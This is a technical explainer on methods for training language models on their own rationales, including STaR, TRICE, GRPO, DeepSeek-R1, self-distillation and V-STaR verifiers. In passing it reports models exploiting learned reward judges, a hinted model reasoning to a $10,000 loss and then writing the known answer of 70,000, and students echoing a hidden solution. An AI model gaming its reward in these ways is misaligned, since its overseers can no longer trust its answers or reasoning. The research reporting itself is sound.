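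## Why answer filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to raise its average reward. For a language model, acting means writing text. If a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward is the model's accuracy. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR is close to the standard method for raising this average.

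### From expected reward to the answer filter

Take one question $x$ with known answer $y$. The model writes a rationale $\hat r$ and an answer $\hat y$ with probability $p(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)$. Let $\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)$ be the reward, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

$$J = \sum_{\hat r, \hat y} p(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)\, \mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)$$

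Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to change the weights so that $J$ rises fastest. The reward for a given text does not depend on the weights, so only $p$ changes. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_{\hat r, \hat y} p(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)\, \mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\, \nabla \log p(\hat r, \hat y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y = y)\, \nabla \log p(\hat r, \hat y \mid x)\big]$$

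This is called a policy gradient. There are too many possible rationales to add up, but the right-hand side is an average over the model's own attempts, so a sample of attempts gives an estimate. For each attempt, the program computes $\nabla \log p$, the direction that ordinary fine-tuning on that text would follow, and multiplies it by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Multiplying an attempt's gradient by 0 has the same effect as deleting the attempt, so one small step of fine-tuning on filtered attempts is also one step of reinforcement learning.

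STaR only approximates the policy gradient. Its greedy decoding makes the estimate less noisy, but the model never trains on its less likely rationales. STaR also makes many updates on one batch of attempts. The formula holds only for attempts from the current model, so the batch is out of date after the first update. In addition, training restarts from the original model, while the attempts come from the latest one.

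Hints are a further departure, because a model that can see the answer samples rationales from a different distribution, $q(r \mid x, y)$. Zelikman and colleagues describe this as an off-policy estimate, meaning that the samples don't come from the distribution being trained. The standard correction weights each rationale by $p(r \mid x)/q(r \mid x, y)$, so that rationales the model would rarely write without the hint count for less, but STaR gives them all full weight.

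### The rationale as an unobserved variable

There is another way to arrive at the filter, from statistics. The data contain questions and answers but no rationales, so a rationale can be treated as a variable that nobody observed. The probability that the model gives the right answer is then a sum over every rationale it might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Phan and colleagues train a model to maximise the average logarithm of this probability over the questions. Expectation-maximisation, the usual method for problems with missing data, alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes the probability of each rationale given the question and the known answer. The maximisation step trains the model on rationales in proportion to those probabilities.

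Suppose a model writes rationale A in 30% of its attempts at a question and rationale B in 10%, both ending in the right answer, and its other attempts all fail. Given a right answer, the probability of A is 75% and that of B is 25%. Filtering by answer produces the same proportions, because discarding the failures leaves three copies of A for every copy of B. If the model could fit these proportions perfectly, its accuracy on the question would rise from 40% to 100% in one round. A would remain three times as common as B even if only B were sound, though this example doesn't show whether filtering favours sound reasoning over many questions.

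The two readings give different weights to hard questions. The gradient of the expected reward is $\nabla p(y \mid x)$, which equals $p(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$. This is four fifths of the gradient of the log-probability for a question that the model solves 80% of the time, but only a fiftieth for one that it solves 2% of the time. Phan and colleagues argue that this is why STaR tends to stop learning from the hardest questions, and they designed their method, TRICE, to avoid the problem.

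### TRICE

TRICE keeps one rationale in memory for every training question. On most tasks, the first one comes from a prompt that includes the answer. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues started from unhinted attempts instead, because hinted ones led to slower training and worse results. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a small batch of questions and have the current model write a new rationale for each, at a temperature of 1.
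2. If the new rationale reaches the right answer, put it in memory in place of the old one. Otherwise, keep the old one.
3. Update the model on the rationales in memory, leaving out any question that still has no correct one.

The successive rationales for a question form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. If the model stayed fixed, the chain would converge to the distribution that the expectation step requires. When the model solves a question 2% of the time, it produces a new rationale for that question about once in 50 visits and trains on the stored one in the other 49. With plain filtering, those 49 visits would contribute nothing to training. The drawback is that the stored rationale may come from a much earlier version of the model.

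TRICE also uses a control variate, a term that averages zero and so reduces the noise in an estimate without changing what it estimates. Let $\tilde r$ be the new attempt and $r'$ the rationale in memory after step 2. The update follows

$$\nabla \log p(r' \mid x) - \beta\, \nabla \log p(\tilde r \mid x)$$

where $\beta$ is roughly the model's current accuracy, estimated from the other questions in the batch. The second term averages zero because the probabilities of all possible rationales always add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and the new attempt is correct, the two terms refer to the same rationale and mostly cancel, leaving a weight of 0.1. If the attempt is wrong, the update raises the stored rationale with a weight of 1 and pushes the wrong attempt down with a weight of 0.9. So TRICE learns little from yet another success on easy questions and a lot from a rare failure. Early in training,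 when $\beta$ is low, it mostly ignores wrong attempts.

Phan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, most with only 150 training examples. They kept the weights of a medium-sized PaLM 2 model fixed and trained only a set of vectors placed in front of the prompt.

| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | GSM8K training questions with a correct rationale |
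|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70.4% | 19.4% | – |
| STaR, with hints | 62.0% | 53.5% | 80.2% |
| Filtering four samples per question | 64.6% | 77.9% | – |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8% | 72.8% | 98.9% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% | 98.8% |

TRICE beat STaR on 24 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. STaR did worse on these tasks than training on answers alone, although it had done better on CommonsenseQA. Phan and colleagues think the model trained with STaR memorised its rationales, since by the end it could reproduce them almost word for word on most tasks. It would then write the same rationales in the next round and learn nothing new.

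On GSM8K, however, plain filtering with four fresh samples per question did best, beating TRICE by 3.2 points. The comparison is inexact because the two runs used different learning rates, but it suggests that much of STaR's deficit came from training for so long on a single greedy attempt per question. TRICE's memory and control variate probably matter more when training data are scarce.

Phan and colleagues also tried the standard correction for hinted rationales, which reweights samples from a second model that saw the answer. Short rationales tended to get the largest weights, because the two models can differ at every additional token, and the rationales sometimes became empty. Careful tuning could prevent this, but the hinted model then learned to reason just as the unhinted one did and add the known answer at the end. In one problem about renovating a house, it calculated a loss of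 10,000 dollars and then gave the answer as 70,000.

### Sampling many solutions per problem

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which draws many random samples per problem in a single round. They first fine-tuned Meta's openly available LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K. Each model then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, using a Python program to detect the wrong calculations. From the rest, they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, added the human solutions, and fine-tuned the pretrained model again on the combined set.

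This raised the accuracy of the model with 7 billion weights from 35.9% to 41.7%, and that of the 13-billion model from 43.0% to 49.1%. The 33-billion model did not improve, scoring 54.6% before and 54.5% after. It had produced more correct solutions per problem than the smallest model (88.7 compared with 53.3), but fewer distinct lists of equations (2.78 compared with 5.25). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the larger model having memorised the human solutions. Keeping the duplicates made little difference to accuracy, which also suggests that variety matters more than quantity. Pooling solutions from four models raised the average to 12.84 distinct lists per problem, and the smallest model's accuracy to 49.3%.

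Singh and colleagues returned to training in several rounds with ReST-EM, named after expectation-maximisation. In the expectation step, the model writes 32 solutions to each MATH problem at a temperature of 0.7, and a filter removes the wrong ones. In the maximisation step, the original model trains on the correct solutions. Each round uses a fixed set of samples, whereas standard reinforcement learning keeps drawing new ones from the model as it changes. Separating sampling from training means the method takes less compute to run on large models.

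ReST-EM keeps at most 10 solutions per problem. Without this limit, a problem the model always solves would have 32 times as much influence as one it solves once. The limit reduces this ratio to 10 to 1. Strict expectation-maximisation would give the two problems equal weight, so the limit brings ReST-EM somewhat closer to the latent-variable reading.

ReST-EM raised MATH accuracy by 5.94 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 points for the largest. Repeating the loop helped the largest model somewhat. It reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. On a smaller set of programming problems, a second round lowered test accuracy while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, a sign of overfitting.

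Singh and colleagues also compared training the model on human solutions with training it on its own, using one solution to each of about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved. The model did better when trained on its own solutions. The researchers suggest this is because those solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway.

### Why higher temperatures hurt STaR

These successes at a temperature of 0.7 seem to contradict Zelikman and colleagues, who found that such temperatures made STaR worse. The policy gradient supports sampling, since it is an average over random draws at a temperature of 1. But it treats every correct answer as equally good, whatever the reasoning behind it, while Zelikman and colleagues wanted a model that reasoned well on new questions.

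The most likely explanation is the strength of the models. GPT-J solved hardly any GSM8K problems at first, while the LLaMA models had already been trained on human solutions before they started sampling. If 40% of a model's attempts are sound and always reach the right answer, and flawed attempts reach it 2% of the time, then 97% of the kept rationales are sound. If only 3% of its attempts are sound, the share falls to about 61%. Raising the temperature makes a weak model's attempts even worse. Phan and colleagues saw correct answers with bad reasoning at a temperature of 1, but their model still improved on most tasks, and they too thought its greater strength might be the reason.

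The type of answer also matters. Phan and colleagues found lucky answers much less common on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions are multiple-choice. This fits their results, in which four random samples beat STaR by 24.4 points on GSM8K but by only 2.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. Yuan and colleagues also had protections that STaR lacked, such as the check on calculations and the human solutions in the training set. They ran only one round, so errors could not build up.

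Lucky guesses can't easily explain why the written working became meaningless on addition, where a random answer is almost never right. GPT-J may have learned to produce sums without relying on its working, since it could add fairly well after being trained without any. The filter would then have accepted stray digits in the working as long as the final sum was right. Nobody has settled how much each factor contributed, because these experiments changed the model, the data and the number of rounds along with the temperature.

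### GRPO and wrong attempts

The answer filter ignores wrong attempts. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) traces to DeepSeek's work on a mathematics model, pushes them down. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts at one question, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which replaces the filter's 1 or 0 as the weight on $\nabla \log p$:

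$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, calculated with the group size as the divisor as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two correct attempts with a total weight of about 3.46 and lowers that of the six wrong ones with the same total weight.

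| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero, so a small constant is added to prevent division by zero. The model then learns nothing from the group. The answer filter would add all eight attempts to the training set if they were correct, even though the model has little left to learn from them. Eight wrong attempts are useless to both methods, and *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that on hard questions, nearly all attempts are often wrong.

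Subtracting the mean, like TRICE's control variate, reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. Raising the probability of correct attempts always lowers the probability of other text, because probabilities add up to 1. The filter doesn't target any particular text for this reduction, whereas GRPO specifically lowers the probability of mistakes the model has just made.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of questions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the division gives larger advantages when nearly all the attempts are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, a group with one correct attempt in eight would have 44% of the total weight of an evenly split group without the division, and 66% with it.

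GRPO also limits how far repeated updates on one batch can move the model. It divides the text's probability under the new model by its probability under the model that generated it, and stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves a set range. Many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

### Filtering and RLVR in reasoning models

When the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The best-documented example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it from a pretrained model using only GRPO, with no fine-tuning on human rationales. Each training step used 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, sampled at a temperature of 1. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were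 in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use trained models to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learned to exploit such judges.

R1-Zero's rationales were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning and filtering in turn:

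1. Fine-tune on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Run reinforcement learning with GRPO, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Have the resulting model write several answers to each of a large set of questions, and keep only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 examples.
4. Fine-tune on these together with about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
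5. Run reinforcement learning again, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as for correct answers.

Step 3 applies the answer filter to a far stronger model than GPT-J. DeepSeek also removed rationales with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. One advantage of filtering over reinforcement learning alone is that developers can inspect and clean the rationales before training on them, mix them with other data, and reuse them to train other models. Step 3 also added questions whose answers a simple rule could not check. For these, another model compared each answer with the reference. In the final stage, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

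*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1's procedure the standard reference for training reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Researchers are still adjusting parts of it. For example, *OR Else* (2026) keeps GRPO's advantage estimates but replaces the rule that limits each update.

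## Teachers that see the answer and students that do not

The answer filter and GRPO both give every token of an attempt the same credit, and the model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which uses a known solution to give each token its own training signal.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. Here the teacher is a copy of the student that also has the solution in its prompt. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the training text.

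### How the method works

For each problem, training goes through three steps:

1. The student sees only the problem and writes one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher sees the problem, a worked solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. Instead, it reads the student's attempt and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token.
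3. An update moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights never change.

Let $x$ be the problem, $s$ the solution and $z = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$ the student's attempt. With $p_S$ for the student's probabilities and $p_T$ for the teacher's, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,s)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_n\right], \qquad D_n = \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, s, z_{<n}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, s, z_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid x, z_{<n})}$$

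$D_n$ is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summed over the whole vocabulary, and it is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities are equal. Suppose the student's next word is either "add" or "multiply", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the teacher, which is given the solution, assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 0.33. The update raises the score of "multiply" and lowers that of "add", each in proportion to the difference of 0.4. This happens whether or not the attempt ends in the right answer.

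The largest differences are often in style. For the smallest model Zhao and colleagues trained, the divergence averaged 0.85 on words such as "wait" and "maybe" and 0.14 on mathematical terms. They therefore capped how much any one vocabulary item could add to $D_n$, which also kept accuracy from collapsing during training.

When STaR uses hints, it trains on whole rationales that the model wrote while it could see the answer. In self-distillation, the student writes without a hint, and the solution affects only the teacher probabilities that the student learns from. Self-distillation also doesn't filter out attempts with wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues compare the two methods by treating $\log p_T(z_n) - \log p_S(z_n)$ as a reward for the token $z_n$, which is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. In STaR, all the tokens in an attempt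 share one reward.

The method needs full worked solutions, whereas STaR needs only answers. Zhao and colleagues used solutions written by a more powerful model, so the student was not learning only from itself.

### The original results

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another hard competition. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three tests, with 12 attempts per problem.

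| Model size (weights) | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, 100 steps | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

After 100 steps, the smallest model had gained 5.4 points and the others 0.2 and 1.6. The scores in the "best" columns are biased upward because each is the highest test score reached during training, chosen separately for each competition. Training beyond 100 steps could make accuracy collapse. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field, Robert and Qader (2026) also warn that a competition like AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences can easily be noise.

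The experiment also had a confounding factor. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes a long exploratory rationale before its answer, and a direct mode, which skips this. The student wrote its training attempts in direct mode, while the teacher scored them in thinking mode. The final tests used thinking mode. So the teacher differed from the student both in seeing the answer and in using thinking mode, and either difference could have produced the gains.

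### Taking the solution away

Between August and November 2026, several groups tried to separate the effect of the solution from that of the difference in mode. The simplest test is to remove only the solution from the teacher's prompt, as Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) did in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. Averaged over the same three sizes of Qwen3, accuracy in thinking mode was 53.5% before training, 56.2% after training with the solution and 55.4% after training without it, so most of the gain did not require the solution.

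Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found much larger gains when they tested the students in direct mode. After 100 steps, students whose teacher saw only the problem did better than those whose teacher also saw the solution, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points from the smallest model to the largest. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. At step 20, the students whose teacher saw the solution had been slightly ahead.

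Qiu and Agarwal suggest that the student learns to do in direct mode some of what it could already do in thinking mode. When the teacher and student use the same mode and neither sees a solution, their predictions are identical at the start, so the student has nothing to learn.

The content of the solution still matters somewhat. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave teachers six kinds of reference for the same problems, from a bare answer to a full trace averaging 4,916 tokens. The smallest Qwen3 model gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with a wrong answer and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing six references, but replacing it with a similarly long solution to another problem lowered accuracy by about 2 points.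 After 50 steps, SmolLM3-3B scored 2 points higher with the full trace than with no reference, but by step 100 its accuracy had fallen below its starting level in both cases.

### An unrelated solution can do better than the answer

Li and colleagues also removed the difference in mode and varied what the teacher saw. They averaged the results over five models and four competitions, for training attempts of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens.

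| Added to the teacher's prompt | Change in accuracy, 256 tokens | Change in accuracy, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 points | −1.0 |
| An unrelated problem and its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

If the teacher were mainly passing on knowledge of the problem, the correct answer should have helped more than a solution to a different problem. In a separate test, whether the answer was correct also seemed to matter little. The smallest Qwen3 model rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 42.2% with systematically wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to 58.9% with wrong ones.

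Li and colleagues conclude that the whole prompt shapes the teacher's predictions, including parts irrelevant to the problem. How much the predictions change is also a poor guide to the result. Showing the teacher only the answer changed them least (an average divergence of 0.016, compared with 0.108 for the full solution) but did the most harm.

One proposed reason for the harm is that a teacher that sees the answer has little need to hesitate, so it gives lower probabilities to words like "wait" and "maybe". The student may then stop reconsidering its steps, which it still needs to do because it can't see the answer. Robert and Qader favour this account. But when Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty on such words, the student used them about as often as before and was no more accurate. Their test used short attempts in direct mode, so suppressed hesitation may still matter for long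 rationales.

### Solving a problem and correcting someone else's attempt

The teacher can use the solution. Qiu and Agarwal collected 35 competition problems that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed in all 12 attempts. In new attempts, it solved none of them from the problem alone and 58.6% with the solution in view. It also recovered from a mistake in a student's attempt in 88.5% of cases with the solution, compared with 63.0% without it.

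The teachers were much worse at recognising mistakes than at recovering from them. Qiu and Agarwal showed each teacher the beginning of an attempt, cut off either before or after its first error, and asked whether the work was correct so far. Even with the solution, the teachers flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the beginnings that contained an error. A teacher can recover by using the solution to solve the problem again, without finding the student's error. This tested what the teachers wrote, whereas training uses their probabilities, but the divergence between teacher and student also did not reliably separate correct attempts from incorrect ones.

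In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Seeing the solution raised the teacher's pass@8 on 725 problems from 76.4% to 95.9%. The student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 66% to 56%, although the test has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to about three.

Some students also wrote phrases like "the given solution" when tested, although their own prompts had never included a solution. The teacher's prompts had, so the teacher presumably assigned some probability to such phrases, and the students learned to do the same. Du and colleagues looked at points where the teacher and student disagreed strongly and let the teacher, whose prompt in this experiment contained an outline of the solution, continue for a few tokens. Within 16 tokens, they counted 507 references to the outline and 64 signs of a correction.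 So self-distillation can teach a student to behave as if it had a hint, even though it avoids training on hinted text.

### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the teacher always succeeds and the student learns nothing. The task is to write a string of $T$ bits that are all the same. The student chooses each bit at random, so it succeeds with probability $2/2^T = 2^{1-T}$, which is 1 in 512 for ten bits.

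The teacher's prompt includes the student's complete attempt. Let $B$ be the last bit of that attempt. The teacher predicts $B$ with certainty at every position. If it wrote a string itself, it would write $B$ every time and always be correct.

Suppose the student has written a single 0 so far. If its attempt goes on to end in 1, the teacher's prediction for the next bit is 1. If the attempt ends in 0, the prediction is 0. Both endings are equally likely, and the student cannot tell from the first bit which one will occur. If it gives probability $p$ to a 1, its average divergence from the teacher is

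$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The student started with $p = 1/2$, so training leaves it unchanged. The same is true at every other position.

More generally, let $q_U$ be the predictions of a teacher with hidden information $U$, and let $\bar q$ be their average over everything $U$ could be, given the text the student can see. For any student $\pi$,

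$$\mathbb{E}[D(q_U \,\|\, \pi)] = \mathbb{E}[D(q_U \,\|\, \bar q)] + \mathbb{E}[D(\bar q \,\|\, \pi)]$$

The student can reduce only the second term, which is smallest when the student matches the average $\bar q$. In the bit-string task, the first term is $\log 2$ and the second is already zero. A large disagreement between teacher and student may therefore contain nothing the student can learn.

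The result changes if only a string of ones is correct and the teacher is given this information. The teacher then predicts 1 every time, so the average is also 1 and the student can learn the task completely. Feng and colleagues prove a general condition for this kind of transfer. On average, the teacher has to favour tokens that make the student more likely to succeed when it continues alone.

Ordinary self-distillation is less extreme than the bit-string task, because a worked solution depends on the problem and not on the student's random choices. Some of the teacher's training signal may still cancel out, for example when a problem has several good solutions and the student's input does not show which one the teacher was given.

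### Changing the teacher

Several newer methods try to make the teacher's guidance easier to learn. PAST trains the teacher as well as the student, and gives the teacher the solution and the student's complete attempt. If the attempt was correct, the teacher is trained to keep its predictions close to the student's. If it failed, the teacher generates continuations and is rewarded for reaching the right answer but penalised for moving too far from the student. This restores the final-answer check that the original method dropped.

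On the three competitions used in the original study, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 38.6% before training, 42.8% after ordinary self-distillation and 48.4% with PAST. Showing the attempt to the teacher without training the teacher added only 0.6 points to the score from ordinary self-distillation, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. The evidence for the 4-billion-parameter model is weaker. PAST scored 48.5% and ordinary self-distillation 47.7% in a single run, and both are far below the 61.2% that Zhao and colleagues reported for that model before any training.

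Du and colleagues instead limit what the teacher sees. They divide each solution into steps and show the teacher only the steps the student has already reached and the ones that come next. They also give less weight to advice that the student finds very predictable or very surprising, since very surprising advice often refers to the hidden material. Their method averaged 72.5% pass@8 over four competitions, while ordinary self-distillation and the untrained model both averaged 65.9%.

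Purified OPSD provides the clearest evidence that a student can learn something from the solution itself. The method shows a copy of the model the solution without the problem to estimate how much of the teacher's preference comes from the solution text alone, then gives that part less weight. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with teacher and student both in thinking mode. After 100 steps, the three sizes of Qwen3 were 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy, whereas ordinary self-distillation left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. Because both were in the same mode, a teacher without a solution would have produced no change, so a difference in mode can't explain the gain.

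Another approach gives the teacher a critique of the student's attempt, written by a separate model that keeps the correct steps and rewrites the wrong ones. Robert and Qader report that this beat using the standard worked solution by 5.3 points. The result is consistent with the finding that teachers are poor at locating errors themselves, but the approach requires running an additional model.

### When the original method still helps

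Without such changes, ordinary self-distillation works best with short attempts and with models that don't already write long rationales. When Li and colleagues limited attempts to 256 tokens and kept teacher and student in the same mode, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gained 3.4 points and the smallest Qwen3 model gained 4.1. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model built for thinking lost 5.1 points, and 9.6 points when attempts could run to 1,024 tokens. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that, with the same problems and references, switching the student from short direct attempts to long thinking ones turned gains into losses.

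The other reason to use self-distillation is that it takes less compute. In 50 steps of training on mathematics, Li and colleagues used it to raise the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0% in 0.66 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). GRPO reached 37.1% in 114 GPU-hours. With the 8-billion-parameter model, self-distillation still took less than a hundredth of the compute GRPO did, but accuracy fell from 64.1% to 60.8%, compared with 63.4% after GRPO.

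## V-STaR and verifiers trained on the rejected solutions

Self-distillation learns from wrong attempts through a teacher that has seen the solution. Wrong attempts can also help train a second model to tell good solutions from bad ones. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the STaR loop for the generator, the model that writes solutions, and trains a verifier on all the generator's attempts, including those the answer filter rejects. At test time, the generator writes many candidate solutions to a problem, and the verifier's scores determine which one is used.

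Verifiers are older than STaR. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on human solutions, sampled many solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a model to predict the label. Such a model is called an outcome-trained verifier, or outcome reward model. Their verifier's training examples all came from one fixed generator, whereas V-STaR collects them from a generator that improves each round.

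### Three rounds of sampling

V-STaR works like this:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the human solutions in the training set.
2. Have the generator write 16 solutions to every training problem. A program marks each one correct or incorrect by comparing the final answer with the known one or, for code, by running the tests.
3. Add the correct solutions to the generator's training data, and all 16, with their labels, to the verifier's. The human solutions go into both sets as correct examples.
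4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the enlarged generator data and return to step 2, for three rounds in all.
5. Train the verifier once, at the end, starting from the model produced in step 1.

On GSM8K, this comes to about 359,000 attempts. Generator training closely resembles ReST-EM, except that it keeps the correct solutions from all earlier rounds.

The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. In one GSM8K problem, Andy walks 50 metres from his house to school, comes back, and then goes to the market, walking 140 metres in total. One attempt subtracts 100 metres for the trip to school and back, and correctly puts the market 40 metres from the house. Another subtracts only 50 and gets 90. Twelve correct attempts and 36 incorrect ones would make 432 possible pairs. Problems the generator never solves are also useful, because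 its wrong attempts can be paired with the human solution.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method from 2023 for training a model on people's preferences between two responses. Hosseini and colleagues treated the correct solution $y^+$ as the preferred response to problem $x$ and the incorrect one $y^-$ as the other. The verifier $V$ then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{V(y \mid x)}{G_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

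The verifier is a language model, and $V(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to solution $y$. $G_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the model from step 1, which stays fixed as a reference. The reward $\hat r$ is therefore positive if training has made a solution more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that $y^+$ is the better solution. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the verifier stays to the reference.

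At the start of training, $V$ equals $G_{\text{SFT}}$, so both rewards are zero, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the correct solution and halves that of the incorrect one. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the rewards are about 0.35 and −0.35, and the loss falls to 0.41. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the same change reduces the loss only to 0.63, so moving the verifier further from $G_{\text{SFT}}$ can still reduce the loss by more.

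At test time, a candidate's score is $V(y \mid x)$. The verifier is a language model, so it could also write solutions, but Hosseini and colleagues found that its ability to solve problems began to decline after a small number of updates, while its ranking of candidates improved greatly over the first 2,000. V-STaR therefore needs one model to write solutions and another to rank them. The decline may be partly because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it can fall even while both solutions become less probable.

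### Best-of-*k*

Pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is correct. Best-of-*k* is stricter, because the attempt with the highest verifier score has to be correct. Hosseini and colleagues estimate it from a larger set of $N$ candidates, sorted from the highest score to the lowest and numbered from 1. If $a_j$ is 1 when candidate $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and no two scores are equal, then

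$$\text{best-of-}k = \sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} a_j\, \frac{\binom{N-j}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The denominator counts all groups of $k$ candidates, and the numerator counts those in which candidate $j$ ranks first. The other $k-1$ members of such a group must come from the $N-j$ candidates ranked below it.

For example, suppose $k = 2$ and there are five candidates that are, from highest to lowest score, correct, wrong, correct, wrong and wrong. They form 10 possible pairs. A correct candidate has the higher score in six of them (the first candidate in four and the third in two), so best-of-2 is 0.6. Picking a candidate at random would succeed 40% of the time. A perfect verifier would reach pass@2, which is 0.7 because three of the ten pairs contain no correct solution.

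### Results with one attempt and with 64

Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 on GSM8K and CodeLLaMA, a version of LLaMA2 trained further on code, on MBPP. They used models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They also tested the GSM8K models on 150 of the easiest MATH problems, and the MBPP models on HumanEval, the set of programming problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex. The methods they compared differ in both training data and the number of attempts at test time:

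| Method | Generator's training data | Verifier's training data | Candidates per test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR with 16 samples per round | Human solutions and correct attempts, three rounds | – | 1 |
| Majority voting | Same as above | – | up to 64 |
| Verifier only | Human solutions | 48 attempts per problem from one generator | 64 |
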